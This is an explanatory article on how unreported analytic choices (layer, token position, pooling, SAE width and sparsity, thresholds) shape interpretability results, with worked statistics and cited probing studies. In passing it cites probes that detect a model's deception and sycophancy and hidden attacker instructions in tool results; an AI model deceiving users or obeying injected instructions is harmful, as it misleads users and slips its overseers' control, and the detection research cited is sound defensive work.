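# Unreported choices of layer, token position, dictionary size and sparsity in interpretability studies

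## What an interpretability result depends on

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what neural networks do by examining the computations inside them. A typical result is "this model represents the topic of a sentence at layer 14" or "these twelve components carry out this task". To get such a result, a researcher must choose which part of the network to examine, which words of the text to look at, which tool to use, and what cut-off makes something count as important. Each of these is an *analytic choice* if other options were also defensible. A *specification* is one complete set of choices, which yields one result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that before inferring any mechanism, researchers should ask how much their interpretation depends on how they measured. Readers cannot answer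 that question if a paper reports only one specification and does not discuss the alternatives.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. For example, a transformer might be given the unfinished sentence "After Anna and Tom left the house, Tom handed the keys to", where the natural next word is "Anna". The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word and the comma count as one token, the sentence has 13 tokens. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector, which is a long list of numbers.

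These vectors then pass through the layers one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process in terms of a *residual stream*, the running vector at each token to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from one token to another, and its MLP (a small feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each token separately. In the notation of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), lightly simplified, the vector after layer *l* is

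r(l) = r(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, a final matrix turns the vector at the last token into a raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and "Anna" should come out near the top.

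Because layers add to the stream, information stays in it unless a later layer removes it, so a property found at layer 14 will often be there at layers 13 and 15 too. Attention only runs backwards, so the vector at the first "Tom" cannot contain anything about the keys, which come later. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for reading the last token position, which is that no other position has access to the entire input.

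A model with 26 layers produces 26 × 13 = 338 residual-stream vectors for this 13-token sentence, each hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Most studies keep only a few of these vectors, and selecting them is already an analytic choice.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A researcher can start with a concept and look for it in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach concept-based. Its standard tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. Suppose the property is that someone gives something to someone else. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences, labels each one, runs them through the model and stores one activation vector x per sentence. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for sentences about giving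 and low for the rest. They usually test the probe on sentences held back from the fitting and report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The recipe uses one vector per sentence, but there are 338 to choose from. The researcher must pick a layer and either a token position or a *pooling* rule that turns many tokens into one value, such as the mean or the maximum. A good score shows that the property is recoverable from that layer with that position or rule. Hu and colleagues stress that this is weaker than it sounds, because a model can carry information that its later computations never use.

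The other approach that Sharkey and colleagues describe is reverse engineering, which takes the network apart first and asks what the parts mean afterwards. Single neurons make poor parts, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Hence the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

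f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f, in which the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder weights the columns of W₂, which are the dictionary's directions, by the remaining entries and adds them up to get x̂, an approximation of x. Each unit of the dictionary is called a *latent*. Lieberum and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may or may not represent. The distinction is useful because whether a latent matches a concept is often in dispute.

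Two settings define the dictionary. Its *width* is the number of latents. Its *L0* is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The researcher controls L0 through the training objective, which is to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error and ‖f‖₀ counts the active latents, so raising λ buys sparsity at the cost of accuracy. With a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 50, about 0.3 per cent of the dictionary is active on a typical token.

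No formula gives the right width or L0. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. They released more than 2,000 SAEs, with several sparsity levels for each model, layer, site and width. For the newer Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers four widths and three values of L0 at each of four selected layers. That makes 48 residual-stream SAEs per model, any of which would be a reasonable place to start, and a coarser set covers every layer.

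A probe or an SAE alone does not show that a component affects the output. To test that, researchers intervene, for example by *ablation*, which means removing or replacing a component's activation during a run and seeing how the output changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model prefers "Anna" to "Tom" by 3 logits. A researcher replaces the output of one attention head and runs the sentence again. If the preference drops to 1, the head matters for this task. If it drops only to 2.9, the head probably matters little, though Hu and colleagues cite evidence that later components can partly compensate for an ablated one.

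Repeating this for every component gives each a score, and the components that score above some *threshold* make up a *circuit*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the network's components and connections that is responsible for a given behaviour. The usual check is *faithfulness*, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. If the ablation reduces the logit difference in favour of "Anna" from 3 to 2.7, the circuit recovers 90 per cent of the original difference.

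Researchers must choose the component, its replacement, the measure of the effect and the threshold. A component can be an attention head, an MLP, a single neuron or an SAE latent. Its replacement can be zero, an average over many texts, or the activation from an altered sentence in which, for instance, Anna hands over the keys. The effect can be measured as a difference between two logits, as above, or as a KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which compares the model's whole distribution p over next tokens with the distribution q after the intervention and is zero only when they are identical. Zhang and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that results from activation patching, the variant that pastes in activations from another run, vary with both the altered input and the metric.

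### Counting the paths

The choices in a study multiply quickly. For example, a researcher might want to know which SAE latents in a 26-layer model represent giving. They could pool each latent's activation over the tokens of a sentence, compute the AUROC of the pooled value for separating sentences about giving from other sentences, and keep every latent that scores above a threshold.

| Analytic choice | Defensible settings in the made-up study | Number |
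|---|---|---|
| Layer | any of the 26 | 26 |
| Pooling | last token; mean; maximum; mean of the last five tokens | 4 |
| Width | 16,384; 65,536; 262,144 | 3 |
| L0 | about 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 | 5 |
| Threshold | AUROC above 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90 | 3 |

The choices combine into 26 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 4,680 specifications, and the researcher could publish the list of latents from any of them as the answer.

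The settings are invented but plausible. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues trained residual-stream SAEs at two widths for every layer and at seven widths for layer 12. They also trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads and of the MLPs, and letting the researcher choose among the three sites would triple the number of specifications from 4,680 to 14,040. But the 4,680 specifications are not independent chances to be wrong, since neighbouring layers hold much the same information. The study needs 26 × 3 × 5 = 390 SAEs, which take a lot of computing if they do not already exist, but once the activations are on disk, the remaining 12 combinations of pooling and threshold take almost no more.

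### The garden of forking paths

Even an honest researcher can report a misleading result, without running all 4,680 analyses and publishing only the most flattering. In *The garden of forking paths*, which is mainly about psychology, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe "fishing" as performing many tests and reporting the best. They distinguish this from a situation they think is far more common, in which a researcher performs one test but would have performed a different one had the data looked different. They write the reported result as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ represents the analytic choices. The p-value assumes a test fixed in advance, so it loses its usual meaning when φ depends on y.

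Their main illustration is a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its wording concerns health care or the military. An effect found only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect found only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher could, in good faith, run a single test of whichever pattern appeared in the data.

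Choosing a test after looking at the data raises the false-positive rate, even if the researcher runs only that test. Suppose no real effect exists, and each of two independent comparisons has a 5 per cent chance of coming out significant. A researcher who looks at the data and tests only the comparison that looks stronger will get a significant result 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent of the time. With 26 independent comparisons, the figure is 74 per cent. For a researcher who picks layer 14 from a plot of all 26 layers and then tests it, the figure would be lower because layers are not independent, but still above the nominal 5 per cent.

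Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, explains that the problem is not simply multiple testing, because it can arise even when a researcher runs only one comparison. He adds that choices in preparing the data matter as much as choices in analysing it, which in interpretability would include pooling as well as the threshold. He prefers to present all the relevant comparisons, ideally combined in one statistical model, rather than preregister a single comparison or correct the most extreme one. Multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible specification and reports the spread of results, is similar.

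Gelman and Loken say these choices matter less when real differences and samples are large and measurement error and variation are small. Interpretability researchers are often in this position, since they can label another thousand sentences far more easily than a psychologist can recruit another thousand people.

### Unreported choices and consequential ones

Whether a researcher reported a choice and whether that choice changed the conclusion are separate questions that are easy to confuse. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in an analysis's code but not in its write-up. A silent decision may be harmless. If a probe's AUROC stays between 0.90 and 0.91 from layer 12 to layer 18, omitting the layer makes the paper harder to reproduce but does not make its conclusion less true.

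A reader who is told "we used layer 14" cannot tell whether the researcher tried one layer or all of them. Even a complete list of what the researcher tried would not show which choices affected the result. To find that out, the researcher has to change a choice and run the analysis again. Two large social science exercises that Balaji and colleagues cite illustrate the problem. In one, 29 teams used the same data to estimate whether soccer referees give more red cards to players of colour, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds, to 2.93, nearly triple the odds. In the other, the organisers coded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, and those decisions explained 2.6 per cent of the variance in results.

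One way a choice can do harm is by inflating a score. If a researcher picks the best of 26 layers using the same sentences that produce the reported score, that score will be somewhat too high, perhaps 0.91 when it should be 0.86. This gap is called selection optimism. The claim still holds in a weaker form, and testing the chosen layer on new sentences will show how much weaker.

The choice can also change the claim itself. For example, one specification may place a concept at layer 8 and another at layer 20, or two thresholds may yield different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that defensible settings attributed the same model's behaviour on the same task sometimes to early layers and sometimes to late ones. This problem goes beyond Gelman and Loken's argument about luck in the sample, because both answers may replicate on new data, so the extra sentences do not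 help.

To measure this second kind of harm, researchers need to quantify how much two answers differ. For sets, such as two circuits, the common measure is Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union. Two circuits of 20 heads each that share 10 of them have a Jaccard similarity of 10/30, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit is common to both. For directions, such as two probes' weights or two latents' decoder columns, the common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Comparisons between SAEs often need both measures. Latents with the same index in two dictionaries don't correspond to each other, so the researcher has to match latents by cosine similarity before counting the overlap, and has to choose a threshold for what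 counts as a match.

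## Choosing the layer

A researcher who has stored a 32-layer model's activations can fit a probe to every layer in little more time than it takes to fit one. The paper will usually report the score for a single layer. How the researcher chose that layer affects the score and sometimes the conclusion.

### Why the score changes with depth

At the first layer, the vector at a token holds little beyond the token itself. A linear probe can read a property of the whole sentence only after several layers have added context. Near the end of the network, the model uses the vector at the last token to predict the next word and may overwrite some information that does not help with this prediction. Probe scores therefore tend to climb steeply, flatten out and dip slightly at the end.

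Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured probe AUROC at ten depths in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They probed for three properties: whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether the model can reach the correct answer to a factual question. For truthfulness in Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, AUROC was 0.821 at layer 6, 0.947 at layer 18, 0.971 at layer 24 and 0.949 at layer 42. From three eighths of the depth onward, AUROC varied by no more than 0.04 for each combination of model and property.

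The layer where the curve flattens depends on the property. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found deception easiest to read at layer 12, sycophancy at layer 19 and high-stakes situations at layer 20. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to build. In their deception data, the two classes differ only in whether the system prompt casts the assistant as honest or deceptive, while a sycophancy probe must combine what the assistant said with whether the user's claim was true. The explanation is plausible, but they tested only three behaviours, and the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, the probe reads a median of 58 tokens per high-stakes example and six per deception example.

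The best depth for a probe does not carry over well from one model to another either. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect when a tool result, such as a fetched email, contains an attacker's hidden instructions. In three models from the same family, the best layer was 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B (29 per cent of the depth), 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B (6 per cent) and 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B (28 per cent). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probed for high-stakes interactions at layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (39 per cent). Bajwa and Poesio used the same training data but chose a layer at 62.5 per cent of the depth in the 8B model, although they also used a different kind of probe and a different score to choose the layer.

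So a researcher cannot simply copy a layer from someone else's paper. Some fix a layer before the experiments, as Sadeghi and Becker did at about 0.44 of each model's depth. More commonly, researchers sweep the layers and take the best, and then it matters a great deal which data they use to compare them.

### How picking the best layer inflates its score

Suppose that a model has 32 layers and that a probe at every one of them has a true accuracy of 0.70. The researcher tests each probe on 200 sentences. The measured accuracy of one probe has a standard error of

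√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032,

so a typical layer will score somewhere between 0.67 and 0.73. The highest of the 32 scores will be well above that. If the 32 estimates are independent and roughly normal, the largest lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the true value:

0.70 + 2.07 × 0.032 ≈ 0.77.

The researcher might then report that the property peaks at layer 19 with 77 per cent accuracy. But no layer is better than any other, and layer 19 would average 70 per cent again on new sentences, because the extra 7 points are selection optimism from choosing the layer with the highest score.

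The multiplier grows slowly with the number of layers, from 1.54 for 10 layers to 2.07 for 32 and about 2.43 for 80. The size of the test set has a much stronger effect, because the standard error is inversely proportional to its square root. With 2,000 sentences instead of 200, the best of 32 independent layers averages 0.72.

Neighbouring layers are not independent, however, and every probe faces the same test sentences, so an easy batch lifts all the scores together. Picking the maximum exploits only the part of the noise that differs between layers. To see how much that helps, write the estimate for layer *i* as

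0.70 + s(√ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ),

where s is the standard error, ρ is the correlation between any two layers' estimates, Z₀ is noise that all layers share and Zᵢ is noise specific to layer *i*. The choice of layer has no influence on Z₀, so the optimism falls from 2.07s to 2.07s√(1 − ρ).

| Test sentences | Best of 32, independent layers | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.767 | 0.747 | 0.721 |
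| 2,000 | 0.721 | 0.715 | 0.707 |

The example also assumes that all the layers are equally good, which is close to the worst case. If one layer had a true accuracy of 0.90 and the rest 0.70, that layer would be chosen almost every time and its score would need hardly any correction. Choosing the best-scoring layer inflates the reported score mainly when many layers have similar true accuracy, even though the choice then makes little difference to the probe.

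### Choosing the layer inside the training data

The simplest remedy is to divide the examples into three sets, fit the probes on the first, pick the layer on the second and report the score on the third. With only a few hundred labelled examples, each set is small. Nested cross-validation gets around this by repeating the process with different splits, so that each example is used for fitting, for picking the layer and for scoring in different rounds.

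In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether a model's activations before it writes any code indicate whether that code will work. The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and its first attempt passed the tests on 178 of 444 programming tasks. A probe reads the vector at the last token of the prompt. Di Cicco considered 40 combinations of layer and regularisation strength, using layers 29 to 36 and five values of C, which limits how large the probe's weights can grow.

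1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks, about 89, as the outer test set.
2. Divide the other 355 or so into five folds. For each of the 40 combinations, fit the probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, rotate until every fold has had its turn, and average the five scores.
3. Take the combination with the highest average and refit it on all 355 tasks.
4. Score that one probe, once, on the 89 tasks from step 1.
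5. Repeat everything for 50 random splits and average the 50 scores.

In each round, the tasks that supply the reported score do not influence the choice of layer. The average AUROC was 0.881, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.008. This score applies to the whole procedure of choosing a layer and then fitting a probe, rather than to any particular layer. Layer 30 came first in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and one of the other five layers in the remaining 13. In a separate sweep, the eight layers' cross-validated scores ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. A researcher who made a single split could have reported layer 29 or 33 in good faith.

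Di Cicco's main claim does not depend on which of these layers scores highest, because the difference of 0.005 between them is trivial compared with the gap between the probe and prompt length as predictors of success. Prompt length alone has an AUROC of 0.657, while the probe still reaches 0.842 after Di Cicco removes the linear effect of length from the activations.

Nested cross-validation protects only against choices that the researcher makes inside it. Di Cicco captured layers 29 to 36 because earlier work had found that high-level properties become easier to separate with depth. The two layers selected most often were the shallowest in that range, so the true peak may well lie below layer 29. The ±0.008 interval measures how the average varies across splits of the same 444 tasks, so it understates the uncertainty about new tasks.

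Bajwa and Poesio likewise choose on training data only. They take the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, keep both members of each matched pair of texts in the same fold, and evaluate on separate datasets. For deception, the training scores were at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the rule of taking the earliest layer selected layer 12. McKenzie and colleagues also choose a layer by cross-validation, but they do so with an early probe design and then compare their later designs at that layer. A layer that suits one kind of probe may suit another slightly less. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that this mildly biases their own comparison, since they choose every layer with their simplest probe, the difference between the two classes' average activations.

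Dong and colleagues openly do the opposite. For each of eight models, they report the layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out set itself, to describe the strongest signal in the model. Those AUROCs run from 0.934 to 0.979 and, by the argument above, are somewhat too high. The inflation is probably small because the held-out set is large. It has 22,691 examples for one of the models, though they come from only 16 combinations of task, attack and system prompt and are far from independent. As a partial check, the probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on about 15,000 examples from two other benchmarks, which were not used to choose its layer. Because Dong and colleagues disclose their selection rule, readers can allow for the inflation.

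### Measured optimism is often small

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured selection optimism directly. They probed 16 models for facts about the spelling of a word, such as its last letter, at 12 evenly spaced layers and with about 800 examples per task. They split the examples into three folds, chose the layer for each fold using the other two, and compared the resulting score with that of the layer that was best overall. The difference, averaged over models, was between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. Twelve independent layers, each with a true accuracy of 0.70 and 800 test examples, would give a difference of 1.63 × 0.016 = 0.026.

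They note that their selection is not fully nested. When fold 1 is the test fold, they judge each layer by its scores on folds 2 and 3, but they trained the probes behind those scores partly on fold 1. Some information from the test fold therefore reaches the choice of layer, and a fully nested comparison might give a slightly different figure.

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep shows how much a researcher loses by fixing the layer in advance. They chose the best probe at each layer on one held-out split and scored it on another. For every model and concept, the layer they had chosen in advance scored within 0.006 AUROC of the best one. The largest gap was for truthfulness in Qwen3.5-9B, where layer 14 scored 0.961 and layer 16 scored 0.967. Their held-out data had 2,938 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment, so selecting the highest-scoring layer would gain little from noise.

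The exact layer therefore hardly matters for a claim like "truthfulness is linearly decodable in the middle of this model". It does matter outside the plateau. In Gemma, the probe for whether the model can reach a correct answer scored 0.650 at one eighth of the depth and 0.937 at the best layer. The exact layer also matters when comparing methods, because an error of 0.02, harmless in a score of 0.90, can reverse the ranking of two methods whose scores differ by 0.01.

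### Layer rules that change a comparison

Layer selection distorts a result more when the result is a difference between two scores, because the selection rule can affect each score differently. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four models to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones, and tested how well the probes work when the wording changes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and had a language model write each one in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet text. They fitted the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the remaining 100 in all four registers. The register gap is the drop in AUROC from textbook prose to the average of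 the other three. The paper reports this gap under three rules for choosing the layer.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Mean register gap |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each model and each register separately | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, best on average over the four registers | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, best on textbook prose alone | 0.160 |

The last rule matches the situation of someone who builds a probe on textbook prose and then applies it to patients' questions for the first time. For Gemma 2 2B, moving from the first rule to the last nearly triples the gap, from 0.064 to 0.177. The first rule, which produces the paper's main figure, chooses the best layer for each register using the same 200 test items that yield the score. The 95 per cent intervals on textbook prose extend about 0.06 on either side, which implies a standard error of about 0.03, close to that in the worked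 example. Each score is therefore probably somewhat too high, though part of this bias cancels when Mishra and colleagues subtract one score from another.

They conclude that wording matters less than the source of the questions, since the same probes lose 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exams. As they note, this holds under all three rules for choosing the layer. The size of the difference, however, depends on the rule. They describe the drop on MedMCQA as roughly twice the register gap, which is true if the gap is 0.095. But they measured the drop at the layer chosen on textbook prose, and under that rule the register gap is 0.160, so the drop is about 1.3 times the gap.

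With a third source, MMLU-medical, the choice of layer even affects whether source or wording matters more. At the layer chosen on textbook prose, the drop on MMLU-medical is 0.12 and the register gap is 0.160, so wording matters more. When each test set uses its own best layer, the drop is about 0.11 and the register gap is 0.095, so source matters slightly more.

Choosing the layer on training data alone prevents optimistic scores, but it also produces the largest register gap here. The best layer for textbook prose is apparently not the one whose signal is most robust to rewording. A researcher who wants a probe that transfers needs some validation data from outside the training distribution, kept separate from the data used for the final score.

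*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difficulty with a different kind of layer choice. The researchers give a model nine numbered sentences, add a vector to its activations at one of them, and ask the model which sentence it was. On the same trials, a probe predicts the sentence from the activation at the last token. Chance accuracy is 11.1 per cent.

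This design involves two layers, the one where the researchers inject the vector and the one where the probe reads. In the released base version of OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the gap in accuracy between the probe and the model depended heavily on the injection layer. When the researchers injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation at layer 6 and read at layer 24, the probe was right on 83.1 per cent of trials and the model on 37.7 per cent. When they injected at layer 0 instead, with the same strength and reading layer, the probe reached 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent, so the gap shrank from 45 points to less than 10. The layer 6 result alone would suggest that the model holds the information but mostly cannot report it.

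The figure of 89.6 per cent is unlikely to result from lucky selection. Rubin and colleagues tried five injection layers and five strengths, choosing the setting on two random seeds and scoring it on a third. They rotated the seeds three ways and chose layer 0 at the highest strength each time. They state that they chose this setting for their main analysis after seeing the sweep. One difference between the probe and the model remains even at this favourable setting. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe already scores 98.3 per cent while the model answers at chance. However, Rubin and colleagues selected the setting for the finished model, and an earlier version might have done better at another one.

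### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

To *steer* a model, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the residual stream and looks at how the output changes. Many researchers reuse a probe's direction for this, but a layer that suits the probe may not suit steering. A probe at layer 28 needs the property to be present in the vector at that layer, whereas a change at layer 28 can affect the output only through later layers, and by then the model may already have used the property.

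Sadeghi and Becker measured both at every depth in their sweep. They steered with the mean difference, the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. They defined the effect as the change in the model's preference for true over false answers for truthfulness, and as the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words for sentiment. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B are typical of how much the two can differ.

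| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: probe AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: probe AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Between layers 10 and 28, the truthfulness probe's score falls by less than 0.01, while the steering effect nearly disappears. The steering effect for sentiment does not weaken over the same layers. One likely reason for the difference is how the effect was measured, since a late layer can directly raise the probability of positive words, whereas a preference for true answers probably depends on earlier processing.

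The interventions in the steering columns do not have equal side effects across layers. Sadeghi and Becker limit the KL divergence that each intervention causes on neutral text, and they set that limit separately for each layer. For truthfulness in Llama, the limit rises about 15-fold, from 0.0004 at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28, so a strict limit is unlikely to explain the weak effect at layer 28.

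Bajwa and Poesio select the two kinds of layer by separate rules. For steering, they look for the block of five consecutive layers with the largest effect on the model's own judgement. They show the model a transcript without the behaviour and ask whether the behaviour is present. They then record PD, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", with and without steering. The effect is

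(PD steered − PD without the behaviour) / (PD with the behaviour − PD without the behaviour),

so 0 means that steering changed nothing and 1 means that it moved the judgement as far as a real example of the behaviour would. The best blocks were layers 11 to 15 for deception and layers 6 to 10 for both sycophancy and high stakes. The best layers for reading were 12, 19 and 20. Only for deception do the two overlap, and for high stakes the best reading layer comes ten layers after the end of the steering block.

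The test may favour early layers. Bajwa and Poesio steer only the transcript tokens, while the answer comes at the end of the prompt, so attention still has to carry the change forward. Their measure also does not always match what the model then writes. When they steered towards sycophancy with the mean difference at a moderate strength, the model's judgement moved away from "sycophantic", but a second language model rated its replies above 9 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with about 1 without steering. The replies also became much less coherent. The best layer to steer therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to change the model's judgement or its behaviour.

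Sadeghi and Becker's sweep also shows that one conclusion in a paper can hold across layers while another depends on the layer chosen. Their central finding, that the best direction for steering lies closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing does, holds in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They also tested whether some intermediate direction steers at least 10 per cent better than the mean difference. For truthfulness, they found no such direction in any of the three models at the layers they had fixed in advance. In the sweep, they found one at two of ten layers in Llama, six of ten in Qwen and one of ten in Gemma. If they had fixed Qwen's layer at 18 instead of 14, they would have reported the opposite result for that model.

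### Why a peak does not locate a concept

A probe scoring highest at one layer in a sweep does not establish that the model represents the concept at that layer. When scores plateau across layers, noise largely determines which layer scores highest, as Di Cicco found across 50 splits. Mishra and colleagues probed only every second layer and still found that a median of eight layers had confidence intervals overlapping that of the best layer.

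Even a clear peak shows only where a linear probe reads the property most easily, and the information may already be present in earlier layers. Acharya and colleagues put words into a sentence containing no question about them, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and probed the word's own tokens. They counted only the accuracy above what simple cues like word length could achieve. For the last letter, 73 per cent of that signal was already present in the embedding, before the first layer. The figure was 82 per cent for the most frequent letter and a little over half for the first letter.

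Reporting only the best layer can also hide two separate signals. When Acharya and colleagues asked for a word's last letter and probed the token just before the answer, accuracy rose to a first bump at about 10 per cent of the depth, which was similar in models of every size. It rose again past the halfway point, much further in large models than in small ones. The best layer may therefore fall on the first bump in a small model and on the later rise in a large one. Comparing only those layers might suggest that large models process spelling later, even though both have the early signal. Acharya and colleagues separated the two signals by repeating the analysis on the first quarter of the layers, where accuracy did not grow with model size, and on the second half, where it did. They leave open whether the late rise reflects new computation or only a change of format that makes existing information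 easier for a linear probe to read.

A high score also does not show that the model uses the information at that layer, as the late layers of Llama illustrate for truthfulness. It does not even show that the model has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues ran their probe on OLMo 3 32B before training, when all its weights were random. With the vector injected at layer 0 and the probe at layer 24, the probe identified the altered sentence in 37.2 per cent of trials, against 11.3 per cent for a control probe with shuffled labels. When they halved the injection strength and used a sweep to choose the probe's layer, the untrained network's best layer was layer 60 in all three rotations of their seeds.

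## Choosing the token position and pooling for a probe

At a given layer, a 400-token passage produces 400 activation vectors, but the label usually applies to the whole passage. The researcher must either use one token's vector or pool all 400. Agarwal (2026) notes in *POOLBENCH* that researchers typically fix one rule, most often the last token or the mean, and do not test others.

### Five rules and two sentences

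Write s_t = w·x_t + b for the probe's score at token t of T. Suppose that a probe for giving produces these invented scores, with 0 as the threshold:

- "Tom gave Anna the keys yesterday": −1, 4, 1, −1, 0, −2
- "Tom gave up smoking": −1, 4, −3, −4

| Pooling rule | Formula | Tom gave Anna the keys yesterday | Tom gave up smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | −2 | −4 |
| Mean | (1/T) Σ s_t | 0.17 | −1 |
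| Maximum | max s_t | 4 | 4 |
| Rolling mean over k = 3 tokens | highest mean of k neighbouring scores | 1.33 | 0 |
| Attention | Σ α_t s_t, with α_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ exp(q·x_u) | 1.44 | −0.93 |

In attention pooling, the researcher trains a second vector q, which determines how much each token counts. The figures in the last row are based on assumed values of exp(q·x_t), which are 4 at "gave", 8 at "up" and 1 at every other token.

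For the first sentence, the last token gives a clear no, the maximum a clear yes and the mean a borderline yes. The maximum misclassifies the second sentence, and no threshold can separate the two sentences by their maximum, because it is 4 in both. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the activations at "Tom" and "gave" are identical in the two sentences. The last token separates them if the threshold moves to −3. Each rule therefore needs its own threshold or a threshold-free measure such as AUROC.

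Text length affects mean and maximum pooling differently. Adding five words that score −1 each would lower the mean score of the first sentence to −0.36 and leave the maximum at 4. But the maximum raises more false alarms in long texts. If each token of an irrelevant text has a 0.1 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 20-token text raises a false alarm 2 per cent of the time and a 400-token text 33 per cent of the time.

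A researcher can also pool the vectors first and score the result. With a linear probe and the mean, the order makes no difference, because

w·((1/T) Σ x_t) + b = (1/T) Σ (w·x_t + b).

Papers use "max pooling" both for taking the highest of the probe's token scores and for applying the probe to the coordinate-wise maximum of the token vectors. These procedures can give different results. For example, a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives two tokens with vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) scores of 3 and −3, so the highest score is 3. The coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 3), which occurs at neither token and scores 0.

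### Where the probe is fitted and where it is scored

A researcher chooses token positions twice, once to fit the probe's direction and once to score new texts with it. In their main experiments, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction and scored texts at the last token. They then kept the same direction but scored every token and took the highest score, which is the scoring method the AxBench benchmark uses. This change lowered AUROC in all six combinations of model and concept, by 0.051 to 0.101 for truthfulness and by 0.043 to 0.078 for sentiment.

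This is weaker evidence against max pooling than it looks, because only the scoring position had changed. Activations in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread from those at the last token, and a direction fitted at the last token does not account for the difference. Some mid-sentence tokens may score high for reasons unrelated to truth. Sadeghi and Becker say that the loss shows a failure to transfer between positions, and that they did not test a direction fitted on all the tokens.

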